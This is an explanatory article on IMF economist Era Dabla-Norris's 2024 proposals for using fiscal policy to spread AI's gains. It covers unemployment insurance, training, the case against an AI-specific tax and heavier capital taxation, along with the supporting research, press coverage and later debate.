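# Era Dabla-Norris on Fiscal Policy and Artificial Intelligence

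## The June 2024 blog post and its background

Era Dabla-Norris is an economist and deputy director in the Fiscal Affairs Department of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), an organization of some 190 countries that lends to governments in difficulty and advises its members on economic policy. Her department works on taxes, public spending and government debt. According to the IMF's biographical page *Era Dabla-Norris*, she leads the IMF's work on fiscal policy and AI and on the *Fiscal Monitor*, its flagship report on public finances.

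Fiscal policy is how a government taxes, spends and borrows. In June 2024 Dabla-Norris and her IMF colleague Ruud de Mooij argued that governments should use it to spread the gains of generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. Their IMF blog post, *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of AI to Humanity* (2024), called for stronger support for people who lose their jobs, more training, and heavier taxes on capital income (profits, dividends, interest and capital gains). They advised against a tax on AI itself.

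### Why AI became a fiscal question

Governments get much of their revenue from taxing work. In the United States, income and payroll taxes bring in roughly 85 percent of federal revenue, according to The Asset. Part of that comes from taxes on dividends and capital gains, but wages are still the largest source. Many countries also fund unemployment benefits and pensions through payroll contributions. A technology that moves income from workers to the owners of machines and software therefore strains government budgets. *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, 2024), the IMF staff paper behind the blog post, says that if the labor share (the part of national income that goes to workers) falls and capital income is taxed at a lower rate, revenue drops while governments need more of it for social protection.

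In a hypothetical country with a national income of 100, workers receive 60 and owners 40, and the government collects 30 percent of labor income and 20 percent of capital income. Its revenue is 18 plus 8, or 26. If AI shifts 5 points of income from workers to owners, revenue falls to 16.5 plus 9, or 25.5, even though tax rates stay the same.

In the example, national income would have to rise by only about 2 percent to make up the loss. An earlier IMF staff study assumed that AI would cut the labor share by 5.5 percentage points and found that output would rise by 10 to 16 percent, enough to raise total tax revenue at the example's rates. The fiscal worry is therefore largely about timing, since layoffs and benefit claims can come years before the growth. Another worry is that some countries will lose work without gaining the profits. Brollo and colleagues single out developing economies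 that specialize in labor-intensive production, since some of that production could move back to richer countries.

The IMF's usual figures for jobs exposed to AI come from that earlier study, *Gen-AI*, which Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues published in January 2024. They treated each occupation as a bundle of tasks and asked how far AI could take over or assist with those tasks. On this measure, almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide have high exposure to AI. The share is about 60 percent in advanced economies, where more people do office and other cognitive work, 40 percent in emerging market economies and 26 percent in low-income countries.

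Cazzaniga and colleagues also measured how likely AI is to complement a worker rather than replace one, taking into account the job's social, ethical and physical setting and the skill it requires. They found that about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies were likely to gain in productivity. For the other half, Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, expected weaker demand for labor, with lower wages and less hiring. She expected some jobs to disappear only "in the most extreme cases". Her post, *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity* (Georgieva 2024), brought the estimate to a wide public.

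People who use the estimate often leave out its limits. It holds the size of each sector and the content of each occupation fixed, and it assumes that people with the same job title do much the same tasks everywhere in the world. It is therefore only a rough guide to the short to medium term, and it cannot forecast unemployment. It does suggest that the risk of displacement reaches well-paid workers, unlike in earlier automation. This matters to a finance ministry because these workers pay more income tax and, where benefits are based on past earnings, receive larger benefits if they lose their jobs.

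### What the blog post argued

Dabla-Norris and de Mooij wrote that AI could eventually raise both employment and wages but still put large parts of the labor force out of work for extended periods in the meantime. Since nobody knows which path the technology will take, they argued, governments should be "agile" and prepare for highly disruptive scenarios.

Their first set of proposals concerns people who lose their jobs. They thought most countries had considerable room to make unemployment insurance more generous and extend it to more workers. This insurance temporarily pays people who are out of work, usually based on their past earnings and contributions. They wanted workers to keep their entitlements when they change jobs, and asked governments to consider wage insurance, a temporary top-up for displaced workers who accept a new job at lower pay. Drawing on past automation and IMF modeling,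 they argued that people with more time to search find work that better suits their skills. They also recommended sector-specific training, apprenticeships and retraining. They proposed comprehensive social assistance, which does not depend on past contributions, for people who stay out of work for long or live where an industry has closed.

Workers in emerging and developing economies are less exposed to AI, but unemployment insurance covers few of them because many work informally, without contracts or payroll contributions. For these countries, the IMF post proposed social assistance, using digital technology to reach more people.

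The authors rejected a special tax on AI like the one others had proposed for robots. They wrote that a chatbot cannot pay a tax and that "only people can do that". But company taxes also fall on people, whether owners, workers or customers, and the authors wanted to strengthen those taxes, so this argument alone does not justify rejecting an AI tax. Their stronger reasons were that an AI tax could slow investment and innovation and would be hard to implement.

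They did want governments to reexamine existing tax breaks and remove any bias for or against automation. Some advanced countries have enlarged corporate tax breaks for software and computer hardware to encourage innovation, but these breaks also tend to reward companies for replacing workers. In many emerging and developing countries, corporate taxes instead discourage automation, which could keep those countries from catching up.

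Dabla-Norris and de Mooij's largest demand on governments was for higher taxes on capital income. They argued that a falling labor share would erode the tax base, that wealth inequality was rising, and that education and social spending would need more revenue. They noted that the tax burden on capital income in advanced economies had fallen since the 1980s while the burden on labor income had risen. The measures they named were stronger corporate income taxes, a supplemental tax on excess profits, stronger taxes on capital gains and better enforcement. They called the global minimum tax on multinational companies "a step in the right direction".

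At the end of the post, the authors wrote that public programs had paid for part of the research behind AI, and that priority should go to applications that benefit society broadly, in education, health and government services. Brollo and colleagues, who were more specific about funding, saw less need for public support of AI innovation in general because AI was already in commercial use. They would direct funds to fundamental research, to infrastructure such as electricity grids and digital connections, and to AI in public services. The blog post does not give the cost of the wider benefits or the revenue from the higher capital taxes.

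### The staff paper and its standing

The blog post is a short public version of the paper, and the IMF published both on 17 June 2024. Seven economists, led by Dabla-Norris and de Mooij, wrote the paper. It contains the evidence that the post only alludes to: a statistical study of how American workers fared where industry adopted robots, simulations of an economy in which automation speeds up, and a comparison of how countries tax software, hardware and buildings.

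The blog post leaves out some of the paper's qualifications. The post asks governments to prepare for highly disruptive scenarios, while the paper asks them to prepare for "both business as usual and highly disruptive scenarios". The paper's simulations also suggest that a temporary automation tax could be justified if displacement proves very costly, although the paper still recommends against a specific tax on generative AI. The post also omits the paper's discussion of unconditional benefits. The paper says that paying one to everyone "may not be desirable at this point", since the damage to labor markets is not widespread and existing safety nets protect people at lower cost in most advanced economies. It adds that if work became increasingly unnecessary, governments would need unconditional transfers to share the gains, and that they should consider how to design such schemes.

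Neither the blog post nor the paper it summarizes is IMF policy. The paper is a Staff Discussion Note, part of a series the IMF publishes "to elicit comments and to encourage debate". According to its cover, the views are those of the authors and do not necessarily represent those of the IMF, its management or its Executive Board, through which member governments oversee it. The blog post, as a summary of the paper, has no higher standing. Still, the work had support from a senior official. The authors thanked Gita Gopinath, then the IMF's first deputy managing director and second-ranking official, for feedback and guidance, and she presented some of the findings before the paper came out.

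### The launch and the press

Gopinath did so on 30 May 2024 at the AI for Good Global Summit in Switzerland. In her IMF speech, *Crisis Amplifier* (2024), she treated the subject more urgently than the blog post does by tying it to the next recession. She argued that profitable firms invest in automation in good times but keep their workers anyway. In a downturn they let those workers go, and only then does it become clear how many have been replaced. She cited research by Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu finding that nearly 90 percent of US job losses related to automation since the mid-1980s occurred in the first year of recessions.

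She saw two further channels. When events differ from their training data, AI trading systems might all move into safe assets at once and drive down the prices of other assets. Companies that rely on AI forecasts might also misjudge production and inventories at the same time. For the labor market, she recommended the same policies as the coming paper: more generous unemployment insurance, training, and tax systems that do not inefficiently favor automation, but no special tax on AI.

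In the speech, Gopinath said that 30 percent of jobs in advanced economies were "at risk of being replaced by AI". This figure matches half of the 60 percent in the January estimate, but Cazzaniga and colleagues had written only that AI may affect those jobs negatively, which includes lower pay and slower hiring. Gopinath did say that she was describing a significant risk and "not making a prediction". The warning spread widely in the days before the paper's release, through Axios' *How AI could roil the next economic crisis* (2024) and Ma's *IMF official delivers stark warning on AI's potential* (2024). By November her view had hardened somewhat. Fortune (2024) reported from its Global Forum in New York that she expected no widespread replacement of workers by AI until a recession.

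At the paper's launch, Gopinath discussed it publicly with Heather Long, a columnist at the Washington Post, according to a photo caption in *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of Artificial Intelligence to Humanity* (2024), IPS's reprint of the blog post.

Dabla-Norris and de Mooij spoke to reporters. She told them that countries could strengthen the tax systems they have "instead of adding on new taxes", Fitzgerald reported in *Countries need to take 'agile approach' in age of AI, IMF says*, for the newspaper The National. She was also worried that many poorer countries have a large share of people who are not in work, education or training and who may struggle to adjust, a concern separate from those countries' exposure to AI. De Mooij described the proposals for taxing capital income as "options that countries can explore", which is milder wording than the blog post's "should".

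Dabla-Norris focused on the transition in an interview with the Financial Times, which Benzinga identifies as the source of her remarks. The News' *IMF raises concerns about rising inequality caused by AI* quotes her as saying that the transition "could be painful for workers". Older workers in particular may lack the skills that employers will want, and may need more time than in the past to acquire them. The support was meant to cushion the transition and keep societies together.

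Most of the coverage led with job losses and inequality, and much of it attributed a staff paper's argument to the IMF itself. The News reported that the IMF had proposed "hiking taxes". The Guardian Nigeria summarized the argument accurately but used "the IMF said" and "IMF staff wrote" interchangeably.

Technology sites focused instead on a carbon tax, which the blog post does not mention. TechSpot opened with a carbon tax on the server farms that run AI, and presented it as a way to make up for tax revenue lost along with jobs. TechRadar's *IMF suggests taxing CO2 emissions caused by AI* carried the subheading that the IMF "is exploring ways to tax AI". The paper mentions the tax only in a footnote and one sentence of the conclusions, as a way to make the price of AI reflect the environmental damage from its emissions.

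The plainest error was in The National, where Fitzgerald listed a "global minimum wealth tax" among the authors' suggestions. The blog post refers to "the global minimum tax agreed by over 140 countries", which sets a minimum effective rate of 15 percent on the profits of multinational companies. A wealth tax falls on what a person owns rather than on income, and no global agreement on one existed. Dabla-Norris and de Mooij did not propose one in the post, and in the main text of the paper wealth taxes appear only in a footnote that refers readers to other IMF work.

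## The 2024 case for stronger unemployment support

When Dabla-Norris and de Mooij asked governments to make unemployment insurance more generous, they relied on the staff paper's study of industrial robots and its simulation of faster automation. The study uses observed outcomes, though for an older technology. The results of the simulation, which covers future automation, depend on its assumptions.

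### Robots in US local labor markets

Fernanda Brollo, the paper's first author, carried out the robot study and described it more fully in a working paper, *Strengthening Social Protection to Pave the Way for Technological Innovation* (2024). The study compared US commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. Its method comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who had found that robots reduced employment and wages in the zones most exposed to them.

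A zone was highly exposed if many of its people worked in industries that later installed many robots. Comparing zones directly could mislead, because companies may buy robots in response to problems that are already reducing employment. Brollo therefore predicted each zone's exposure from robot adoption in the same industries in European countries that were ahead of the United States in robotics. A slump in one American town cannot explain why Danish or French factories bought robots. The study covers 2000 to 2007. Adoption was much slower in the 1990s, and after 2007 the financial crisis strongly affected US benefit programs.

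American states set their own unemployment benefits, so Brollo could compare generous and less generous systems within one country. Brollo multiplied each state's maximum weekly benefit in 2000 by the maximum number of weeks it paid, and split the states at the median of the result.

On average, one more robot per thousand workers (roughly the increase over the whole period) lowered the share of people in work by about 0.6 percentage points and hourly wages by about 0.8 percent, relative to other zones. Employment fell by similar amounts in generous and less generous states, but wages fell about two-thirds less in the generous states. Workers without a college degree accounted for most of the difference in wages.

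Brollo credits better job matches, but this is an inference because the study did not measure match quality. The study also provides evidence mostly about larger payments, because most states paid benefits for at most about 26 weeks and differed mainly in the weekly amount. It therefore offers little direct support for paying benefits for longer, which Brollo and colleagues also suggested to give people time to retrain.

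Each additional robot per thousand workers also raised the poverty rate by 0.3 percentage points, when the national rate was about 11 percent. Unemployment insurance did not remove this effect, but social assistance offset most of it in states that paid more under Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the main US cash program for poor families. This is the paper's best evidence that governments need both kinds of support.

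States with generous benefits may differ from others in ways that also protect wages. Brollo replied that any such difference would have to soften the fall in wages without affecting employment. This rules out, for example, the possibility that average wages held up because generous benefits led the lowest-paid workers to stop looking for work and so drop out of the average. Employment would then have fallen further in the generous states, and it did not.

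The result could have other explanations. A higher state minimum wage, for example, could protect the pay of workers without degrees without changing employment much. Brollo reports that the results hold after allowing for fixed differences between states, but this does not rule out a state policy that changes how wages respond when robots arrive. The result is good evidence that wages fell less in states with generous benefits, but weaker evidence that the benefits were the reason.

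### A simulated automation shock

For the simulation, Brollo and colleagues built a model of a typical advanced economy with two identical sectors. Each sector uses workers, ordinary capital and automated capital, which can replace workers. At the start, unemployment is 7 percent and benefits replace half of a worker's previous wage. Finding a job takes time, and moving to the other sector is difficult because workers may lack the right skills. Workers cannot fully insure themselves against losing their jobs.

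The shock begins with a 300 percent rise in the productivity of automated capital in one sector by 2030. Firms in that sector gradually replace workers, and its employment falls by 20 percent over about 15 years. Some displaced workers look for jobs in the other sector, but firms advertise fewer vacancies because retraining these workers is costly, and unemployment rises. The unemployed cut their spending sharply because benefits are their only income in the model. People who still have jobs save more in case they lose them, which weakens demand further.

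The economy later recovers. Final goods require output from both sectors, so as the automated sector expands, demand for the other sector's output grows. The other sector eventually hires more people than the automated one lost. Wages end up about 15 percent higher than before the shock, and unemployment settles below its starting level. In this model, the case for unemployment support therefore applies only to the years between the shock and the recovery.

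The authors base the size of the shock on a projection by the consulting firm McKinsey that automation could replace 20 to 30 percent of the time people spend on work activities by 2030. They acknowledge that the projection includes shorter hours as well as lost jobs, while their model includes only lost jobs. When they tried a shock about half as large, output rose by about 17 percent, and the transition was milder but still costly.

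### Permanent and temporary benefit increases

The authors tested two ways of raising benefits, both paid for with taxes on wages. (In a separate run, they used a temporary tax on automated capital instead.) The first is a permanent increase of 1 percentage point in the replacement rate, the share of the previous wage that the benefit replaces. The second is a temporary increase that depends on unemployment. Once unemployment is more than 1 point above its normal level, the replacement rate rises by 0.6 times the previous quarter's gap between actual and normal unemployment:

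replacement rate = 50 + 0.6 × (last quarter's unemployment rate − 7)

Suppose unemployment was 9 percent last quarter. The gap is 2 points, so the replacement rate rises by 1.2 points to 51.2 percent, and someone who earned $1,000 a week receives $512 instead of $500. At an unemployment rate of 7.8 percent, the rule adds nothing because the gap is below 1 point. The paper's main text states the rule with a factor of 0.6, but the annex's parameter table gives 0.4, which would reduce the $512 payment to $508. Under the permanent design, the same person would receive $510 whatever the state of the economy.

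Both designs reduced the fall in spending by unemployed people. The permanent increase also discouraged job search and raised unemployment, which lowered overall welfare in the model. The temporary increase gave the best result because it pays more when jobs are hardest to find and costs nothing once unemployment is back to normal.

An extra $10 or $12 a week is a small change, far from the broader coverage and longer payments that the authors recommend. The simulation supports making an increase in benefits depend on the state of the labor market, but it does not show how generous benefits should be.

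The robot study only loosely supports the temporary design, although the authors describe the two as consistent. The generous states in the study paid higher benefits all the time. Brollo estimated whether robots reduced employment more where benefits were higher, but not whether generous benefits reduce employment in general. The study therefore cannot show whether a permanent increase does the harm that it does in the model.

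### What training adds

In the model, training is a subsidy that reduces the cost of hiring people who need new skills. Firms then advertise more vacancies, unemployment rises less and wages fall less during the transition. Combining temporary benefits with training reduces the costs of the transition and moves workers to the other sector faster.

This result depends on the assumption that training works. As outside evidence, the authors cite US programs that train people for a particular industry, such as health care or manufacturing. Participants earned 14 to 38 percent more in the year after finishing, and the gains lasted. The authors are less sure about older workers and ask governments to compare retraining with alternatives such as early retirement.

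Dabla-Norris kept to this package in a January 2025 talk at the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office. The slides, *AI and Role of Fiscal Policies* (Dabla-Norris, 2025), recommended a temporary increase in unemployment insurance together with training subsidies, and safety nets that allow for prolonged unemployment. By the end of that year, some experts at an IMF workshop on AI had warned that retraining becomes less reliable when the occupations people train for are shrinking, according to *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026).

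### People outside unemployment insurance

In the model, every unemployed worker receives a benefit, but Brollo and colleagues report that almost half do in advanced economies. Most countries require a minimum period of contributions, which typically excludes temporary workers and people who have just entered or returned to the labor force. Payments usually stop within a year. Brollo and colleagues wanted governments to extend coverage to the self-employed and others without standard contracts, but did not simulate this.

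Coverage is much lower in emerging and developing economies. A separate simulation for these economies used a smaller, more gradual automation shock to compare two government responses, both of which combined unemployment benefits with training. In one, the government responded strongly and had its programs running two and a half years after the shock. In the other, it did less, and training began only after five years. The stronger, faster response limited the damage and brought the productivity gains sooner. Because the responses differed in both size and speed, the comparison does not show which mattered more.

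Dabla-Norris and her coauthors note that unemployment insurance may help each unemployed person more in a poorer country than in a rich one, because people in poorer countries have smaller savings and find it harder to borrow. But these countries' governments have less money and weaker administration. A country that could provide the stronger support in the simulation probably already has some of the money and administrative capacity it needs.

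A universal basic income would avoid these gaps in coverage by paying everyone regardless of work or income. The authors thought it was premature in 2024 and noted that it could be expensive because it would also cover higher earners hurt by AI. Their alternative was a guaranteed minimum income, which goes to poor households and shrinks gradually as their earnings rise, so that taking a job still raises their income. They wanted governments to combine it with training and help finding work.

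### Whether the evidence carries over to generative AI

The robots of the early 2000s mainly displaced people in manual and routine jobs, while generative AI affects more office and professional work. In the robot study, generous benefits made the most difference to workers without college degrees, so the evidence is weakest for many of the people whose jobs AI now threatens.

State unemployment benefits typically replace about half of past wages up to a weekly maximum, so high earners get back a smaller share. With a maximum of $500, someone who earned $3,000 a week gets back a sixth of their wages. Higher earners may also have savings to live on while they look for work. Brollo and colleagues concede that social protection could be worth less if AI displaces older, skilled workers with more savings.

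A larger weakness is that the simulation applies the shock to only one of two equal halves of the economy, so a 20 percent fall in employment there amounts to about a tenth of all jobs. The other half has no automation and needs more workers. Generative AI could affect many industries at once, leaving displaced workers with fewer places to find work. The authors recognize this danger and write that if machines could do all cognitive work within a relatively short period, governments would have to rethink unemployment insurance, for example by varying benefits with the length of unemployment and linking them more closely to training.

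Another job-search model shows how much the assumption matters. In Wang and Wong's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (2026), AI learns from workers and displaces them if they and their employers cannot agree on new terms. With US figures, productivity triples but employment falls by 23 percent, with half of that loss coming within five years. A temporary benefit is of limited use to people who have no job to move to. But this too is a model, and in one of its possible long-run outcomes, unlimited progress in AI raises employment.

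Early US data offer some evidence that moving between jobs has become harder. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) found that since large language models arrived, the rates at which workers find jobs and switch employers have fallen more for those highly exposed to AI than for others. AI may not be the cause, since hiring in the same occupations may have slowed for other reasons. They also found that highly exposed workers now change what they do within their existing jobs more often, a kind of adjustment in which unemployment insurance plays no part.

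### The US debate in 2026

By 2026 American writers were debating whether unemployment insurance could handle job losses from AI. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for strengthening it rather than building a basic income. The program already exists in all 50 states and responds automatically when people lose work, whatever the cause, which helps when nobody knows how large the disruption will be or whom it will hit first.

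The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organization, doubts that unemployment insurance reaches enough people. Its *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites 2026 data in which benefit claims did not rise with unemployment. Eligibility rules, limited funding and difficult applications keep people out. *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, also from Equitable Growth, warns that millions of workers whom AI may affect will get nothing unless policymakers act. If this is right, raising the replacement rate does little for many of the people who need help, and wider access should come first. The IMF simulation cannot test this, because nobody in it goes without benefits.

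Several economists and policy researchers would add other programs. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* lists wage insurance and training alongside larger unemployment benefits. The US has offered both under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for workers who lose their jobs to imports. The article suggests modernizing the program and opening it to people who lose their jobs for other reasons, but notes that such spending would use up part of the revenue from faster growth. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends piloting wage insurance and applied training now, because they would be useful under very different forecasts for AI and jobs.

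Wage insurance appeals to Brollo and colleagues because people collect it only after they take a new job. It makes it easier for them to accept lower pay and start work sooner, whereas a larger unemployment benefit gives them more time to search. The team thought wage insurance could shorten unemployment and suit people who benefit less from training, but did not include it in their simulations.

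Dabla-Norris has since returned to the subject with two coauthors of the 2024 paper, Daniel Garcia-Macia and Anh Nguyen. Their study, *From Insurance to Reallocation: Labor Market Policy Responses to AI Shocks*, was still forthcoming in April 2026. Barhoumi and colleagues cite it in support of retraining, better job matching and wage insurance rather than slower AI adoption. They also warn that few eligible people may use such programs if applying is complicated or carries a stigma.

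## The 2024 case against an AI tax and for taxing capital more

In most of their simulations, Brollo and colleagues paid for larger unemployment benefits by taxing wages. An obvious alternative is to tax the machines and software that displace the workers. The blog post dismisses this idea in one short paragraph, but the paper includes more arguments for it.

### Arguments over an automation tax

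The usual argument against such a tax rests on a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They showed that taxes should not distort how firms produce things, even when every available way of raising revenue does some damage. If a machine can do a day's work for $90 and a worker for $100, a $15 tax on the machine makes the worker cheaper, so the firm spends $10 more to produce the same output. It would be better to let the firm use the machine and tax people's income or spending instead. By this principle, all kinds of capital should be taxed at the same rate, with no special tax on robots, software or AI.

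The example assumes that the displaced worker soon finds other work worth $100 a day. If the worker is unemployed for months instead, society loses that output, and the firm that automated bears little of the loss. In a model that Acemoglu and Restrepo built with Andrea Manera, a tax on automation can therefore raise welfare by preventing the least useful automation, where the machine is barely cheaper than the worker. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi add that displaced workers often cannot borrow to get through the transition.

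Brollo and colleagues point to limits in both studies. The argument from borrowing supports a tax during the transition but not in the long run. In the other model, a special tax is justified only if the government cannot freely adjust its general taxes on capital and labor. If it can, taxing capital more heavily relative to labor is enough. A tax on layoffs would charge firms more directly for the benefits that their former workers claim, but it could also discourage hiring and lower productivity.

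Wage inequality is another argument for taxing automation. A government with no better way to redistribute income might use a tax to slow automation and protect the pay of workers who compete with machines. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated the best tax for this purpose at 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's price.

Even this small tax might not suit generative AI. Robots mostly replace people in middle-skilled routine jobs, so a robot tax raises those workers' pay relative to both higher and lower earners. This reduces inequality at the top of the wage distribution but increases it at the bottom, and Uwe Thuemmel found that the best policy could be either a tax or a subsidy. Generative AI affects a wider mix of skills, which makes a tax's effect on inequality even harder to predict.

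### The simulated tax

Brollo and colleagues tested an automation tax in the same model they used for unemployment benefits. They compared funding the benefits during the transition with a temporary tax on automated capital and with a temporary tax on wages. With the tax on automated capital, firms replaced fewer workers and unemployment rose less, but productivity was lower, and so were average wages over the 15 years they measured.

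Switching to the automation tax was likely to lower welfare when displaced workers faced modest costs in moving to the other sector. When those costs were large, the switch raised welfare, even if the government placed no value on redistributing income from capital owners to workers. The authors concluded that the case for taxing generative AI is stronger if it disrupts work faster and more deeply than past automation did.

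The result compares an automation tax with a wage tax, which does harm of its own, so it does not show that an automation tax is worth having for its own sake. The paper also does not explain how a government could tell early in a transition whether the costs would be large enough.

The model also assumes that the government knows exactly which capital replaces workers. In practice, tax law classifies assets by features such as how long they last, which give little indication of whether they replace workers or help them. The same AI subscription might help one law firm's paralegals work faster and let another firm dismiss them. If similar assets faced different rates, companies would relabel them to pay less tax. They could also produce or locate their AI abroad. For these reasons, the paper recommends against a specific tax on generative AI.

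The IMF post leaves out the simulation, so its advice looks inconsistent. It rejects an AI tax without qualification, even though the paper's case for one is strongest in the scenarios the post urges governments to prepare for. In her January 2025 slides, Dabla-Norris showed that taxing automation raises welfare when adjustment costs are high, but added that AI taxes are difficult to implement.

A corporate tax applies to profits however a firm earns them, while an AI tax singles out one way of producing, and this is the useful distinction between them. The post's line about chatbots does not help to choose between the taxes, since people also bear the cost of corporate taxes. A government could collect an AI tax from the businesses that sell or use AI, just as it collects corporate tax from companies.

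### Tax breaks for software and hardware

Ordinary corporate taxes can also speed up or slow down automation. Economists measure this with the marginal effective tax rate, the share of the pretax return on a break-even investment that tax takes:

marginal effective tax rate = (pretax return − after-tax return) / pretax return

Suppose investors need a 5 percent return after tax and the corporate tax rate is 20 percent. A profitable firm buys $1,000 of software and deducts the whole cost at once, which is called full expensing. The deduction saves it $200 in tax, so the software costs it $800 after tax relief, and it keeps 80 percent of what the software earns. These two effects cancel out, so software that earns 5 percent before tax also earns 5 percent after tax, and its marginal effective tax rate is zero.

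If the firm puts up a building instead, it has to spread the deductions over the years the building takes to wear out. The building must earn 6.25 percent before tax to leave 5 percent after tax, so the effective tax rate on the building is 1.25 / 6.25, or 20 percent. This tax system favors software over buildings by 20 percentage points.

Brollo and colleagues compared how 85 economies taxed different types of assets, using data up to 2022. Germany, the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore and Hong Kong tended to tax purchased software and computer hardware less heavily than buildings. Most other economies, especially developing ones, taxed them more heavily than buildings. Most countries therefore already had something like an automation tax. Purchased patents and other intellectual property had a tax advantage almost everywhere.

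These differences matter for jobs only if the favored assets replace workers. The evidence for this is fairly strong for software. When software becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, firms use about 1.7 percent more of it relative to labor, according to research the paper cites. Computer hardware tends to replace less skilled workers and complement more skilled ones, while machinery tends to complement workers in general. But each category is broad, and software includes many AI tools that help people do their jobs. The same problem of definition counts against an AI tax, but it is less serious here because a government can stop favoring software over buildings without deciding which programs destroy jobs.

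In July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act made full expensing for software and hardware permanent in the United States, although the authors had wanted governments to reconsider this tax preference. The 2017 tax law had introduced it, and the paper expected it to expire by 2026. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites estimates by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes the budget for Congress. Over the coming decade, the CBO puts the marginal tax rate on break-even investments at around 6 percent for business equipment and, after the next few years, around 21 percent for nonresidential structures.

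### The case for taxing capital income

Brollo and colleagues propose addressing the revenue problem by taxing capital income more, whether or not it comes from AI. Some older economic theory holds that the best tax rate on capital income is zero, because taxing it discourages saving. Brollo and colleagues reply that this result depends on conditions that later work has found implausible, and that most economists now accept some tax on capital income.

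Their argument from inequality is that capital income is highly concentrated. In European countries, the 10 percent of people with the most capital income receive between 60 and 95 percent of all capital income, while the 10 percent with the most labor income receive between 20 and 30 percent of all labor income. If AI moves income from wages to profits, much of that income will go to a small group.

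The revenue argument depends on the gap between tax rates on labor and capital. In the early 1980s advanced economies taxed labor and capital income at similar average rates. By 2018 the rate on labor was almost 10 percentage points higher than the rate on capital. Capital taxes had fallen substantially in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and Canada, while in France and Italy the gap had grown mainly because taxes on labor rose.

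In the earlier example of a country that taxes labor income at 30 percent and capital income at 20 percent, a fall in the labor share from 60 to 50 percent would cut revenue from 26 to 25 percent of national income. Raising the capital rate to 22 percent would make up the loss. If the country had taxed both kinds of income at 26 percent, the shift would not have changed its revenue. In emerging and developing economies, average tax rates are generally higher on capital than on labor, so the same shift would by itself raise revenue. This part of the argument therefore applies mainly to advanced economies.

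Taxing capital less than labor also encourages avoidance, because self-employed people can often choose to report their earnings as profits rather than wages. This may be one reason why the measured labor share falls when corporate taxes do. In the paper's estimates for advanced economies, a cut of 1 percentage point in the corporate tax rate is associated with a fall of 0.1 percentage point in the labor share, although the statistical evidence is weak. With an effect this small, higher corporate taxes would do little to restore the labor share. They would mainly raise revenue from profits.

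The authors proposed measures that apply at different stages. Governments collect corporate tax before profits reach shareholders, who may delay or evade tax on them. Automatic exchange of bank information between governments makes it harder for shareholders to hide the income they do receive. A tax on excess profits would apply to earnings above the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile. The authors would apply it to all industries and coordinate it across countries, because companies can easily move the intangible assets behind AI. Capital gains mostly escape tax until the owner sells, and in the United States gains on assets held until death escape income tax altogether.

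Dabla-Norris and de Mooij also counted on the global minimum tax to limit competition between countries for company profits. Under its rules, a country where a large multinational's profits are taxed at less than 15 percent can collect the difference through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the parent company's home country can collect the difference, and if that country does not either, other countries where the group operates can.

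In January 2026 the countries in the agreement accepted a "side-by-side" system that exempts groups with US parents from the rules for home countries and other countries, because the United States has its own minimum taxes. US groups still owe domestic top-up taxes in countries that levy them. Since many of the largest AI companies are American, the agreement now protects taxes on AI profits less than seemed likely in 2024.

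### Recent alternatives

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, agree that governments will have to rely less on taxing labor, but for now they would tax consumption rather than capital. Their paper is about a future in which machines can do virtually all paid work, a more extreme case than the 2024 work covers. They thank Dabla-Norris for comments.

They first show how quickly labor taxes lose their use. In their model, if s is the labor share and ε measures how strongly work responds to after-tax pay, the most that a labor tax can raise, as a share of output, is

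s / (1 + εs)

With ε at 0.5, this maximum is about 46 percent of output when the labor share is 60 percent, and less than 10 percent when the labor share is 10 percent.

People pay a consumption tax whatever the source of their money. A constant 25 percent tax on spending is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. Unlike a yearly tax on returns to capital, it does not penalize people for saving now and spending later. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax replacing all other taxes in the United States would need a rate of about 37.5 percent. They would return money to everyone in equal payments, which makes the whole system progressive. They accept taxes on capital as a supplement if evasion or administrative problems limit the consumption tax.

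Their result in favor of consumption taxes requires that people can borrow freely and that differences in earning power do not change over time. Those assumptions fit poorly when AI is displacing workers, some of whom lose much of their earning power and cannot borrow. The IMF paper is about such a period, so the theory is a weaker reason to drop capital taxes than it first appears.

The two teams are closer on excess profits. Korinek and Lockwood would tax these heavily, since investors would have made the same investments for a lower return. In theory, a corporate tax with full expensing for every investment and no deduction for interest would fall only on returns above the normal one, even at a high rate. This suggests that the main fault in the US system is the uneven use of full expensing across assets and its combination with interest deductions, rather than full expensing itself. That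 combination can turn the tax on a debt-financed investment into a subsidy.

Korinek and Lockwood are also more open to some AI taxes than the blog post is. While people remain the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood would allow taxes on AI services that households buy, including taxes on tokens, the small units of text that language models process. Countries could collect these through existing sales or value-added taxes and exempt business use. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly avoid taxing robots and computing hardware in this phase because that would discourage investment. The Tax Foundation, a US research organization, also recommends moving toward consumption taxes, whatever happens with AI, and warns against designing tax policy for "outlandish" scenarios.

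Korinek and Lockwood do consider one such scenario, in which AI systems come to own most capital and keep reinvesting the proceeds. Little of their output would then reach people as consumption, and governments would have to tax the capital itself. In their simplest model, people live on the revenue from this tax, and a higher rate leaves less capital to grow. If people value consumption next year at β times consumption today, the best yearly rate is 1 − β, or 4 percent when β is 0.96. Under other standard assumptions about people's preferences, it is about 11 percent. They suggest building such a tax on the corporate income tax, which already applies to "non-human legal entities". On this view, an AI system could pay tax if the law let it own property.

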